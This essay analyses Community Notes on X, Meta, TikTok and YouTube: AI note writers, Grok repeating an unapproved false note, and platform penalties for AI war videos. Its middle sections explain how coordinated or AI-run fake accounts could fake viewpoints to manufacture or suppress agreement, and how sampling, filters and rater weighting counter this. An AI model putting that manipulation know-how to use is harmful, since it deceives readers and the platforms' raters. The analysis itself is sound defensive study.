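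The MSNBC footage was genuine. Jacobson and Tuquero (2025) found in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017* that four Boston-area television stations and one in New Hampshire had broadcast similar views that day.

People accusing MSNBC of fraud shared screenshots of the draft, even though the image reproduced by Lead Stories includes the words "Not shown on X". According to BBC Verify, Grok also repeated the false claim several times, apparently because it had found the draft. People then shared Grok's answers alongside the draft, so one unapproved note looked like two sources.

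*An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) identified the note's writer, an account called Zesty Walnut Grackle, as the most prolific contributor since the start of September, with 1,143 notes. The account later acknowledged the error in another note, which included a screenshot of the first.

The Columbia Journalism Review found other mistakes in AI notes that raters stopped. One note claimed that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, although he was serving his second term when it was written. That error is easy to catch, but to reject the Boston note for the right reason, a rater had to open its links and notice that they didn't show the footage.

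A false draft could also end up in later notes. Li and Bakker found that 2.6 per cent of human notes linked to Grok, and their own AI writer used Grok to gather evidence. If Grok repeats an unapproved note, a contributor or another AI writer may cite Grok's answer without knowing its source. Hiding drafts from Grok until raters approve them would prevent this but wouldn't stop the screenshots.

### What approval of an AI note certifies

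None of these studies systematically checked whether the AI notes were true. R Street treats a Helpful verdict as a sign of quality, and so do Miller and colleagues. R Street read some rejected AI notes and found that they were often accurate but missed the point of the post, which is little evidence of how accurate the notes displayed by X were. Miller and colleagues cite the medical team's study of vaccine notes, but it was published in 2024, before AI writers joined.

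Li and Bakker come closest to testing accuracy, by looking at sources and the reasons raters gave. The websites their AI writer cited were more reliable than those people cited, averaging 3.48 versus 3.21 on a 0-to-5 scale for factual reporting, counting only sites that had a rating. But a reliable site can publish a page that doesn't support the note.

Raters who approved of a note were more likely to praise its sources if AI had written it (58.2 against 51.2 per cent for human notes). In unfavourable ratings, raters called AI notes argumentative or biased less often than human notes (15.4 against 22.3 per cent). They called the two incorrect about equally often (24.0 against 22.6 per cent), and chance could explain the difference. Because AI notes drew fewer unfavourable ratings, raters may have seen fewer errors in them overall. Still, the clearest advantages of AI notes were in tone and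 sourcing, which raters can notice without checking the facts.

This weakens Baxter's argument that agreement between opponents leads to accuracy. If an AI writer removes the partisan tone, opponents can agree more easily on true notes, but they also lose a warning sign that a note may be false.

A higher display rate doesn't prove that AI notes are more accurate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose people write 900 true notes and 100 false ones, and raters approve 10 per cent of the true notes and 2 per cent of the false ones. X displays 92 notes, of which 2.2 per cent are false. Now suppose an AI also writes 900 true notes and 100 false ones, but writes more persuasively, so raters approve 20 per cent of its true notes and 8 per cent of its false ones. X displays 188 notes, about twice as many, of which 4.3 per cent are false.

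A more accurate writer could produce the same rise. If 50 of its 1,000 notes were false, and raters approved 20 per cent of the true ones and 2 per cent of the false ones, X would display 191 notes, one of them false. R Street's 18.0 per cent would fit either case.

The AI label may make raters more careful, or it may make them hostile. De and colleagues found that 4.8 per cent of suggestions on collaborative notes objected to the use of AI. R Street points out that the public data can't show whether raters judge a note differently when they recognise it as AI-generated, because the label and the AI writing always appear together.

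*Beyond the Crowd* offers part of a better test. Its researchers asked GPT-4.1 whether each AI-written health note distorted its sources before they judged whether the note was helpful. This would probably have caught a note like the Boston one, if the model read the links correctly. But they tested notes offline rather than notes that X's raters had judged, and a note can accurately summarize a source that is wrong. A direct test would follow the vaccine study and have experts check a random sample of displayed AI and human notes on the same subjects, without knowing who wrote each one.

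## Whether false raters can manufacture agreement

People who rate notes are supposed to catch mistakes by AI note writers. This works only if the raters are real people who vote sincerely, and X can't directly observe whether they are. Its software infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so raters can fake one. If one person controls accounts with seemingly opposing views, the formula scores their shared approval the same way as agreement between real opponents.

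*Gaming Consensus*, by researchers at Stanford and members of X's Community Notes team, used X's public data to simulate how false ratings could change a note's status. Fewer than ten added ratings could push as many as 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold for Helpful, but none of the notes that already scored at the Not Helpful level.

Those 10.7 per cent are not all false notes, because the lower half also contains sound notes that score low for having few ratings. The test covered only the core formula, without the filters X adds to it, and ignored ratings that arrive once a note is displayed. On the other hand, its simplifications may have overstated the number of ratings needed.

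### What the filters check

One filter looks for raters whose ratings are correlated. BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) reported that X extended it in May 2025 to cover coordination between a note's writer and its raters. According to an X statement quoted by Social Media Today, when the software finds "anomalous correlations in ratings", those ratings stop counting towards Helpful status. The software can also refit the model without the suspect ratings and look for notes whose scores change a lot, such as from 0.43 to 0.25.

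This filter relies on patterns across ratings, so it works best against a group that rates many notes together and can easily miss one that acts only once. It can also penalise honest people, because members of the same forum may rate the same notes alike without coordinating.

Another check recomputes each note's score without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, which would be about 1,070 accounts in the June 2026 data. If the score falls below a safeguard level, the note has to collect more ratings. This makes sense because the most active 1 per cent cast nearly a quarter of all ratings. It also makes it harder to reuse a few false accounts, since heavy use puts them in the excluded group. But it doesn't stop false accounts that rate only as often as ordinary contributors, and it delays sound notes that mostly heavy users have rated so far.

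X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings, and sometimes more, from each side of the viewpoint axis. A bloc on one side can't meet this condition, however large it is. The rule adds little protection against accounts that feign opposing views, which can meet it because the software uses the same inferred viewpoints to decide which side each rater is on.

X could make all manipulation harder by raising the threshold for Helpful or requiring more ratings, but either change would also hold back or delay good notes. According to *Gaming Consensus*, adding more viewpoint dimensions might lead the model to treat differences over writing style or humour as divisions to bridge. Agreement between people who like jokes and people who don't is weak evidence that a note is fair.

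### Why random selection makes numbers matter

As a result of the study, X deployed a defence that uses population-sampled ratings, which it requests from randomly chosen contributors. The software computes a second score from those ratings alone. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, the note can't become Helpful.

If 30 honest contributors choose to rate a note and ten false accounts join them, the false accounts cast a quarter of the ratings. If X instead picked 40 raters at random from 1.07 million honest raters and the same ten false accounts, the expected number of false accounts in the sample would be 40 × 10 ÷ 1,070,010, or about 0.0004. The table repeats the calculation for larger groups.

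| False accounts | Their share of ratings if all of them choose the note | Expected number in a random sample of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | Over 99% | 3.4 |
| 535,000 | Over 99% | 13.3 |

A group would need a third of the whole pool, or 535,000 accounts, to supply a third of the sample. Faking a viewpoint well can make a vote count for more, but it can't get an account into the sample. If X samples 1 per cent of contributors, the group needs on average a hundred accounts for each vote in the sample.

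The protection depends on how many raters can judge a note, which can be far fewer than 1.07 million because they must be able to read its language. If 2,000 genuine contributors read that language, 1,000 false accounts would make up a third of the pool of raters.

False accounts' share of the ratings also depends on how often they respond compared with real people. Suppose 1 per cent of the pool is false and X sends 1,000 requests, ten to false accounts and 990 to real people. If every false account responds but only one real person in ten does, the false accounts cast 10 of 109 ratings, or 9 per cent. X could watch for this, because accounts that answer every request are unusual.

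Small samples also limit how strict the filter can be. If 70 per cent of contributors would approve a note, five or fewer of a random ten will approve it about 15 per cent of the time. The filter therefore has to tolerate fairly large differences between the two scores, or it will block many sound notes by chance. *Gaming Consensus* bases its case for the filter on the proportion and does not report a trial on live notes, so it is unclear how large a difference X allows.

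The filter can only keep notes from appearing. Simulations suggest that a determined minority of raters can vote down a sound note, and the filter doesn't bring it back. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of notes published from one side, which could signal coordinated suppression. They warn that X's estimates of a note's slant can be inaccurate, so the platform would need another way to tell which side a note belongs to. They also suggest a filter aimed at raters who undervalue published notes.

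### Giving careful raters more weight

Sampling affects who votes. Goyal, Arora and Goel's measure of how well a rater's votes track quality changes how much each vote counts. Written here as q_u, it multiplies the note score in X's formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + q_u × i_n + f_u × f_n

The software estimates a weight, q_u, from each rater's whole history and counts their ratings towards a note's score in proportion to it. X's present formula is the case in which q_u is 1 for everyone.

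For example, suppose 30 honest raters, 15 from each side, judge a poor note, and six on each side approve it. With the constants from the earlier worked example, the note scores 0.18. Ten false raters, five on each side, then approve it. Under X's formula, the score rises to 0.31. With the weighting, if each false rater has a q_u of 0.475, the average for the altered raters in the researchers' test, the score rises to 0.26. The weighting removes only about a third of the gain in this case.

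*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* tests the method on 45 million ratings of 365,431 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Raters seem to differ consistently in how well their ratings track quality. When Goyal and colleagues split each person's ratings into two random halves and measured quality tracking in each, the correlation between the halves was 0.41 overall and 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings. A low q_u is therefore reliable for people who rate often but much less so for occasional raters.

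The method also needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings than X's formula to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy here means closeness to the same model's later estimate, so a model that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also do well. Goyal and colleagues checked for this with artificial ratings of notes whose true quality they knew. When 30 per cent of the raters were bad, the weighted method's error was 0.143, compared with 0.194 for the standard formula. With no bad raters, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.101 and 0.107.

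To test coordination, the researchers created 100 groups of established raters, each group drawn from one side, and had them reject highly rated notes from the other side. The table shows how much less the targeted notes' scores changed than under X's formula, measured by the average squared change.

| Raters in each group | Reduction in the change to targeted notes' scores |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2% |
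| 20 | 28.9% |
| 40 | 38.8% |
| 80 | 31.4% |

These groups were suppressing notes. The test doesn't include accounts that feign opposing views to get a note published, so we can't assume the figures apply to manufactured agreement.

Under this method, a rater with a good record could still act in bad faith later, and a large enough group could shift the note scores that the software uses to judge every rater. New raters also start with a q_u of 1, the same influence they have now. Starting them at zero would be safer, but notes would take longer to collect enough weight, and honest newcomers would have no influence until they had built up a record.

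The method also risks rewarding conformity. Goyal and colleagues answer that the viewpoint term accounts for political dissent, and that if an expert notices a flaw early, later ratings will agree with the expert's. That is reasonable for a claim that news reports will soon settle, but less convincing for a good AI-generated picture that fools both sides. If most raters never find out, the few who recognised the fake will have voted against the consensus, and their ratings will count for less.

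### What investigators have documented

The best-documented case comes from the 2024 British general election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that worked together to remove notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. The five wrote notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes with identical wording, and rated down 97 per cent of the corrective notes on the same posts. Two of them were active almost exclusively during the election.

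The identical wording and shared targets are strong evidence of coordination, but nobody knows who ran the accounts. The effect of the coordination is less certain. The targeted posts lost visible notes more often than usual, but other Conservative supporters may have rated the notes down independently. The group didn't always succeed, and some of its objections were sound.

Evidence from Telegram is weaker on both counts. Besides Shadow of Ezra's appeal against the note on Jacqueline Kennedy, CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) found at least twenty other cases in which that channel or another, called The General, asked subscribers to rate notes on its posts as unhelpful. The number of subscribers who followed these appeals is not documented. Those who did may have sincerely disliked the notes, which would make this a campaign by real raters rather than false ones.

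Social Media Today goes well beyond this evidence when it names organised groups as one reason most notes never appear. Manipulation may keep some notes from appearing, but more than half of the notes with Needs More Ratings status have fewer than ten ratings, so lack of attention is a much more common cause.

The documented cases all involve attempts to hide notes, and none shows accounts feigning opposite viewpoints to get a false note published. The Stanford and X team ran its experiments offline, without manipulating live notes. Hiding a note is easier because a group only has to prevent agreement. Manufactured agreement would also be harder to recognise, since the result would look like an ordinary Helpful note. The lack of known cases is therefore only mildly reassuring.

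### What capable AI changes

People who run many accounts get tired, reuse phrases and lose interest. Software can keep going for months and vary its behaviour from one account to the next, which weakens checks that rely on accounts being careless or alike. It can meet a minimum account age, for instance, just by waiting. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, make it easier to create and manage accounts at scale. It recommends that Meta at first leave countries with a history of large disinformation networks out of the expansion.

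X said in August 2026 that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts, according to *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026). About 200 of them had been posting in ways that could manipulate the American debate over AI and energy. This isn't evidence that any of the accounts rated notes, but it suggests how large networks of fake accounts can be. If all 200,000 had enrolled alongside 1.07 million honest raters, they would make up about 16 per cent of the pool, or about six of every 40 randomly chosen raters.

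Sampling therefore works only if enrolment keeps most false accounts out. The phone check matters more once X samples its raters, because an operator then needs huge numbers of accounts and the check limits how many one operator can enrol. AI can imitate a careful contributor, but the operator still needs hundreds of thousands of phone numbers from trusted carriers. X could demand stronger proof of identity, though this would shut out some genuine contributors.

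Meta's check is looser in one respect, since it accepts two-factor authentication instead of a phone number. A second login step protects an account but doesn't show that a separate person owns it. Meta also admits people from its waiting list gradually and at random, so a group can't count on getting its accounts in together.

AI could also produce false agreement without any false accounts. A contributor with a real phone number might ask an AI assistant whether a picture is genuine and rate the note as it suggests. Suppose 40 people rate a false note that calls a real photograph AI-generated, and half of each side approves. The note scores 0.27 and stays hidden. Now suppose eight people on each side consult the same assistant, which wrongly supports the note, while the other 24 still split evenly. Approval rises to 28 of 40, the score rises to 0.43, and X can show the note.

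Neither the phone check nor random selection would stop genuine raters from relying on the same assistant. If they let it decide all their ratings, their histories would gradually become alike, and the model would place them at the same point on the viewpoint axis. If they asked it only about pictures, they would keep their separate viewpoints, and the model would count their shared errors as agreement between people with opposing views. The Oversight Board raises a similar concern about AI note writers, whose reasoning may converge because developers train them on overlapping data.

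It is unknown how many raters already rely on AI or are AI themselves. The Board treats AI-run manipulation as a risk that Meta still has to measure, and asks the company to collect data on it.

### Open code helps attackers and auditors

X publishes its scoring code and rating data for auditors, but anyone planning to manipulate notes can study them too. X delays the ratings by 48 hours, which makes them less useful for influencing a note that is still being decided.

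Most of what outsiders know about the weaknesses comes from the same openness. The studies by Truong and colleagues and by Goyal and colleagues both relied on it. The Stanford researchers found the problem of feigned viewpoints in the public data, and X added a defence and released the code for it before the paper came out. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes, so they had reason to present the defence favourably, but outsiders can check the code.

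If X gave up secrecy entirely, some defences would weaken more than others. A filter for suspicious patterns becomes somewhat less effective once people know what it looks for, but random selection works almost as well as before, because knowing the rule doesn't help an account get chosen. X therefore has good reason to rely more on sampling and enrolment checks than on hidden thresholds.

Manipulation is harder to check for on Meta and TikTok because, as a public comment to the Oversight Board points out, neither publishes contributor data comparable to X's. Meta told the Board that it had detected no coordinated manipulation of its notes, but outsiders can't tell whether there was none or Meta failed to find it. Meta says it plans to release data on a par with X's, including the ratings for each note.

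However, published ratings don't reveal who is behind an account. Finding out usually takes the platform's own records or specialist investigators, and there may now be fewer of those investigators. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) uses X's discovery of the Chinese network to discuss the American counter-disinformation infrastructure that has since been dismantled, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center. DiResta is not a neutral observer, since she helped run one of the research projects caught up in that dispute, but the gap she describes matters here because researchers can use X's data to show that accounts vote together, while only X can check whether they share an owner.

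## What platforms let notes decide about AI-generated content

On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, a community note does little more than add text to a post, but on X it can also cost the post's author money. A note that wrongly calls a genuine video AI-generated misleads readers on any platform, and on X it could also cost a war reporter their income.

The more harm a false note can do, the surer a platform should be before it acts on one. Suppose a note has a probability p of being true. Acting on it does some good, B, if it is true and some harm, H, if it is false. On average, the good outweighs the harm when

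p > H ÷ (H + B)

If a false note does as much harm as a true one does good, the platform needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that a note is true. If it does nine times as much harm, the platform needs to be more than 90 per cent sure. X's main scorer requires the same score of 0.40 whether a note corrects the date of a film or leads to a penalty.

| Judgement on a post | What follows |
|---|---|
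| Published note, Meta | Readers see the note, and no ads run beside the post. The author gets no strike, and the post can spread as before. |
| "False", "altered" or "partly false" from a fact-checker, Meta outside the United States | Readers see a notice. Meta may demote the post, stop recommending it and reject it for ads. |
| Helpful note, X | The post earns its author nothing. |
| Undisclosed AI video of an armed conflict, X | The author loses all payments for 90 days, and permanently after another violation. |

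### X's rule on war videos

X announced the 90-day penalty on 3 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran. AI-generated footage of the war was spreading on the platform, and some accounts posting it could earn money from the attention. 404 Media (2026) describes a video, shared thousands of times, of missiles landing near the Dome of the Rock in Jerusalem. The video had a note, but the account that posted it was still eligible for payment.

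Nikita Bier, X's head of product, wrote that creators who post AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI would lose their share of revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again, but could keep posting. X would find violations through "any post with a Community Note", metadata from generative AI tools or other signals.

This was X's first requirement to disclose AI content of any kind, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). It applies only to videos of armed conflict posted by creators whom X pays. It doesn't cover synthetic pictures, such as the one of Ayatollah Khamenei's corpse that Silverman and Mantzarlis found. It also doesn't cover real footage of another war or clips from video games, both common in wartime. A creator who switches from AI video to a miscaptioned clip of an old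 battle risks losing only the money from that post.

Bier also didn't specify how much a note proves. A note may object that a clip comes from an earlier war, which isn't evidence that AI made it, so someone at X presumably has to read the note. Bier wrote that notes would flag violations to X, which suggests but doesn't guarantee some kind of review. Bier didn't explain what happens if the note later loses its Helpful status, as nearly a third of displayed notes do.

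### How money changes the incentives

If a creator earns $1,000 a month from 100 equally popular posts, a note that takes away one post's pay costs the creator $10. A note that leads to a 90-day suspension costs about $3,000, which gives the creator 300 times as much financial reason to keep the note from appearing.

Creators can avoid the risk by disclosing their use of AI, which is the purpose of the rule. If hiding it would bring in an extra $100, doing so is worth the risk only when the chance of getting caught is below about 3 per cent. For a popular video, the chance from notes alone is probably higher than that, since X displayed 11 of the 49 notes in Silverman and Mantzarlis's sample of war fakes. Counting fakes for which nobody had written a note would lower the rate, but metadata and other signals would raise it.

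The threat is much weaker for people who use disposable accounts, since they lose little if an account has no other income. It doesn't deter people who spread fakes for political reasons and don't want the money.

Creators who have posted a fake have a strong motive to block a note on it, and they often have many followers whom they can ask to rate the note down. Forcing a false note onto genuine footage is harder, but a group that dislikes a war reporter now also has more reason to try, because the note could cut off the reporter's pay as well as discredit the video. Some honest raters may withhold approval from an accurate note if they know that their vote could cost somebody three months' income. No published study has tested whether any of this happens.

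The rule also lets people who post fakes keep a good deal of money. In Silverman and Mantzarlis's sample, posts with displayed notes had more than 36 million views and posts with undisplayed notes had 47 million. If X acted only on displayed notes, more than half of those views would have gone to posts that drew no penalty.

### What X has done since

The clearest sign of enforcement comes from Bier, who told of finding one person in Pakistan running 31 accounts that posted AI war videos, according to ThePrint. The accounts were all hacked, and their usernames had been changed on 27 February to "Iran War Monitor" or similar. Bier said X was getting much faster at detecting such accounts. This is weak evidence that the rule works through notes, because X would have reason to act against hacked accounts whatever they posted, and Bier doesn't mention notes as the way X found them.

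Bier also attributed 99 per cent of cases to people trying to make money, according to NDTV. If that is roughly right, payments are a sensible target, but he made the remark in a reply on X and it was not a measurement. X does not appear to have published how many creators it has suspended under the rule, or how many of those cases began with a note.

In September 2026, X replaced revenue sharing with a new scheme and kept its war-video rule. X's *Original Content Rewards Program* (2026) requires creators to apply, verify their identity and show at least 500,000 impressions from verified users in the previous 90 days, which should make disposable accounts less profitable. A post with a Helpful note earns nothing, whatever its subject. Creators can appeal a suspension, so X now decides some disputes that start with a note. X says it may adjust the war-video rule as the conflict develops.

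The terms also exclude content "created or posted using automated means". Social Media Today points out that this could cover all AI-generated pictures and video, although X hasn't said so.

### Meta's notes in place of fact-checkers

Meta ended its US fact-checking programme when it brought in notes. Fact-checkers rated factual claims, but not opinions or politicians' speech. They also did not rate media as inauthentic if it already carried one of Meta's AI labels and the user had disclosed the misleading part. Contributors, however, can write notes on nearly any public post, including opinions and politicians' posts.

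Contributors on Meta's platforms can't write notes on ads, however, so notes can't label a paid scam that uses a deepfake of a celebrity. Meta has had to deal with such cases in other ways. Silverman and Mantzarlis report that it sued four advertisers for impersonating celebrities and brands.

Some of Meta's design choices differ from X's. Notes can run to 500 characters, and a contributor's first ten ratings don't count. Meta notifies people who reposted or commented on a post before its note appeared. It also told the Oversight Board that it does not plan to admit AI note writers. Contributors may use AI to help write a note, but a person has to submit it.

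Jahangir (2026) reports in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* that Meta published about 900 notes in the programme's first six months, while it put fact-checking labels on roughly 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union over a similar period. Meta's software applies one fact-check to many copies of a post, so the labels do not represent 35 million separate judgements. The gap is still very large if the aim is to warn readers.

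By September 2026, Meta reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, interprets the 50,000 as published notes and calculates that there are only 0.036 per contributor. If so, publication has risen from 150 notes a month in the first six months to roughly 4,000 a month afterwards. If the figure instead counts proposed notes, and Meta still publishes about 6 per cent of them, only about 3,000 have appeared.

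A few notes on very popular posts could account for most of the 200 million viewers. None of these figures shows how many notes concern AI-generated media or how many misleading posts went without one. Begeek's *Meta veut remplacer le fact-checking par les Community Notes* (2026) reports that only 3 per cent of the items that the news agency AFP had debunked also received a note on Instagram, which is a small indication of coverage.

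### The Oversight Board's advice

Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out when it expands notes beyond the United States. In its answer, published on 26 March 2026, the Board neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion. It found that notes could improve debate if they had enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation, but it seriously doubted that they could serve as Meta's main response to misinformation that isn't harmful enough to remove.

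Two of the Board's reasons were speed and coverage. It cites an analysis of five high-profile accounts that pushed false information during the 2024 riots in Britain, which followed an attack in Southport. The accounts published 1,060 posts at the height of the riots, and only one received a community note. Their posts had more than 430 million views. Many of the 1,060 posts may have contained nothing to correct, so the figure doesn't show how many falsehoods went without a note. Another reason was that notes need reliable reporting to cite, including the work of fact-checkers. Meta has renewed fact-checking contracts outside the United States for 2026, reportedly with less money.

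The Board also found that when users request a note on a post that software predicts will break Meta's rules, the post becomes less prominent in the feed where contributors look for posts to annotate. Posts that come close to breaking the rules may therefore be the least likely to get a note.

AI agents make networks of false accounts easier to run, so the Board also wanted Meta to provide data showing that its safeguards work before bringing notes to countries with a history of large disinformation networks.

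The Board's advice was firmest on crises and protracted conflicts, where it does not think Meta should introduce notes at all. People on one side of a war may lack safe internet access, so the other side's raters dominate. Armed groups and governments have strong reasons to manipulate ratings. Two groups that usually disagree may also share a hatred of a third, and the software would count their approval of a note attacking that third group as agreement across viewpoints. Such a note could lead to violence, and an accurate note might arrive too late. Meta told the Board that it had no provisions for adapting or suspending notes in a crisis.

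X had done almost the opposite three weeks earlier, when it attached its heaviest note-related penalty to videos of war. The Board's reasoning is an argument against treating a wartime note as sufficient proof, though not against requiring disclosure.

### Meta's reply and the Latin American test

The Board's only formal recommendation was that Meta report every six months on the criteria it uses to choose countries and show how it applied them. Meta's public reply, *Community Notes PAO*, last updated on 5 June 2026, describes its response as "implementing in part". Meta says it will update the Board on its progress and on any criteria it considers, which may include a risk matrix and a delay during elections. It does not commit to the six-month schedule or to leaving out any particular country, and it isn't obliged to follow the Board's advice.

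On 9 September, Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. People there can sign up as contributors, but the public doesn't see their notes, and fact-checking continues during the test (Loupia, 2026, *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*). Once Meta is confident that notes work well, it intends to publish them and end its fact-checking programme in these countries. The Oversight Board and LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, have asked Meta not to replace professional fact-checking.

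The list of countries includes Nicaragua and Venezuela, which Freedom House has long rated "not free". The Board had suggested consulting rankings from Freedom House and other organisations, and recommended leaving repressive countries out of the first rollout until Meta could show that it protects contributors. The Board did want Meta to test before launching, and a test with hidden notes can't mislead the public. But contributors are at risk as soon as they rate notes about a government, even while those notes are hidden. Meta says it keeps contributor accounts separate from user profiles, but the Board did not have enough technical detail to judge whether that is sufficient.

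A hidden test also can't show how ratings change after a note appears or whether readers share the post less, though it can show whether raters agree and how fast. Meta hasn't published what result would count as success, which is Mündges's main complaint.

### TikTok and YouTube

TikTok launched Footnotes in the United States in 2025 to supplement its fact-checking partnerships. Contributors write and rate footnotes under a bridging rule like X's. YouTube's 2024 pilot, also in the United States, invited selected users to write notes. At first, the outside evaluators who already judged YouTube's search results rated them. YouTube's examples were modest, such as pointing out that a song is a parody or that old footage is being presented as current. Unlike X, neither company has published a penalty for AI-generated content that is tied to these notes.

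### Notes as the main label

The case for making notes the primary label is stronger than it looks from the display rates. Notes add information without removing or demoting anything, and the Oversight Board considers that a proportionate response to falsehoods that don't threaten imminent harm. No company official or outside organisation decides the verdict. This has won notes some unusual supporters, including Sarah Rogers, a State Department official who helped restrict travel to the United States for people who study disinformation or regulate platforms. She praised X's rule as a complement to its notes.

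The Board found in earlier work that professional fact-checkers never review the overwhelming majority of posts in their queues, and some countries and languages have hardly any fact-checkers. Volunteers can also handle questions that neither a fact-checking label nor an AI detector is built for. If someone posts an openly AI-generated clip of a politician with a caption implying that it shows a real speech, the useful correction is a sentence about what the clip leaves out. Agreement across viewpoints is good evidence that the sentence is fair to both sides.

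Requiring agreement across viewpoints is a weakness when a convincing fake fools people on both sides. If notes are the only label a platform uses, it has no other way to catch the fake.

### Notes beside fact-checkers

Most people who discussed fact-checking in their comments to the Board wanted both fact-checking and notes. Fact-checkers can do things that raters can't do from a screen, such as contacting the photographer or obtaining an original file. They can also publish a finding that a suspected photograph is genuine, whereas X doesn't display notes that defend a post. Contributors already cite fact-checkers' work in many of their notes.

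The European Fact-Checking Standards Network proposed a "fast lane" in which certified fact-checkers' notes would appear automatically, or their votes would count for more. Automatic approval is faster, but it removes the requirement for agreement across viewpoints, which is the main reason for readers on both sides to trust a note. Extra weight would have to be large to make much difference. Using the constants from the earlier worked example, a true note on a convincing video that only 43 per cent of 40 raters recognise as AI-generated scores 0.21. For the note to reach 0.40, a fact-checker's approval would have to count as about 21 ordinary ratings, spread evenly across both sides. One organisation's rating would then count about half as much as all the others combined.

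A less drastic arrangement would keep ordinary voting and the agreement rule but show raters the fact-checker's evidence sooner. Enough raters would still have to read it.

### Notes beside automatic AI labels

Software can check a file as soon as someone uploads it. Volunteers can't do that on a platform where users write about 350 million posts a day, according to Social Media Today. X now relies more on automatic tagging because it is much faster, Hutchinson reports. The labels X previewed in November 2026 are meant to explain why the software flagged a post and how the author used AI. Creators can dispute the labels, and X intends to train the software on the disputes. People who post fakes have as much reason to dispute a label as people who post genuine pictures, so X will have to decide which disputes to believe before training on them.

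Faster labelling also produces more mistakes. Suppose users post 20 million pictures and videos a day, of which 5 per cent are AI-generated. Software that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would label 900,000 items correctly and 190,000 wrongly. The wrong labels from a single day would be twice the number of notes X published between November 2025 and August 2026. Software that relied only on watermarks or signed metadata would wrongly label far fewer items, but would miss AI-generated files that have lost their marks or never had any.

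Automatic labels are also limited, because they show only that someone used AI, which is true of both a harmless illustration and a fabricated air strike. A note can explain that the strike never happened. A penalty like X's would work best if it combined notes with automatic labels. A note could stop payment for the post while X looked for a watermark, the original footage or other evidence before suspending the account. Under X's current rule, either a note or metadata can trigger the penalty. Requiring a second kind of evidence would let some people who post fakes keep earning money, but it would protect a reporter whose real footage looked wrong to raters on both sides.
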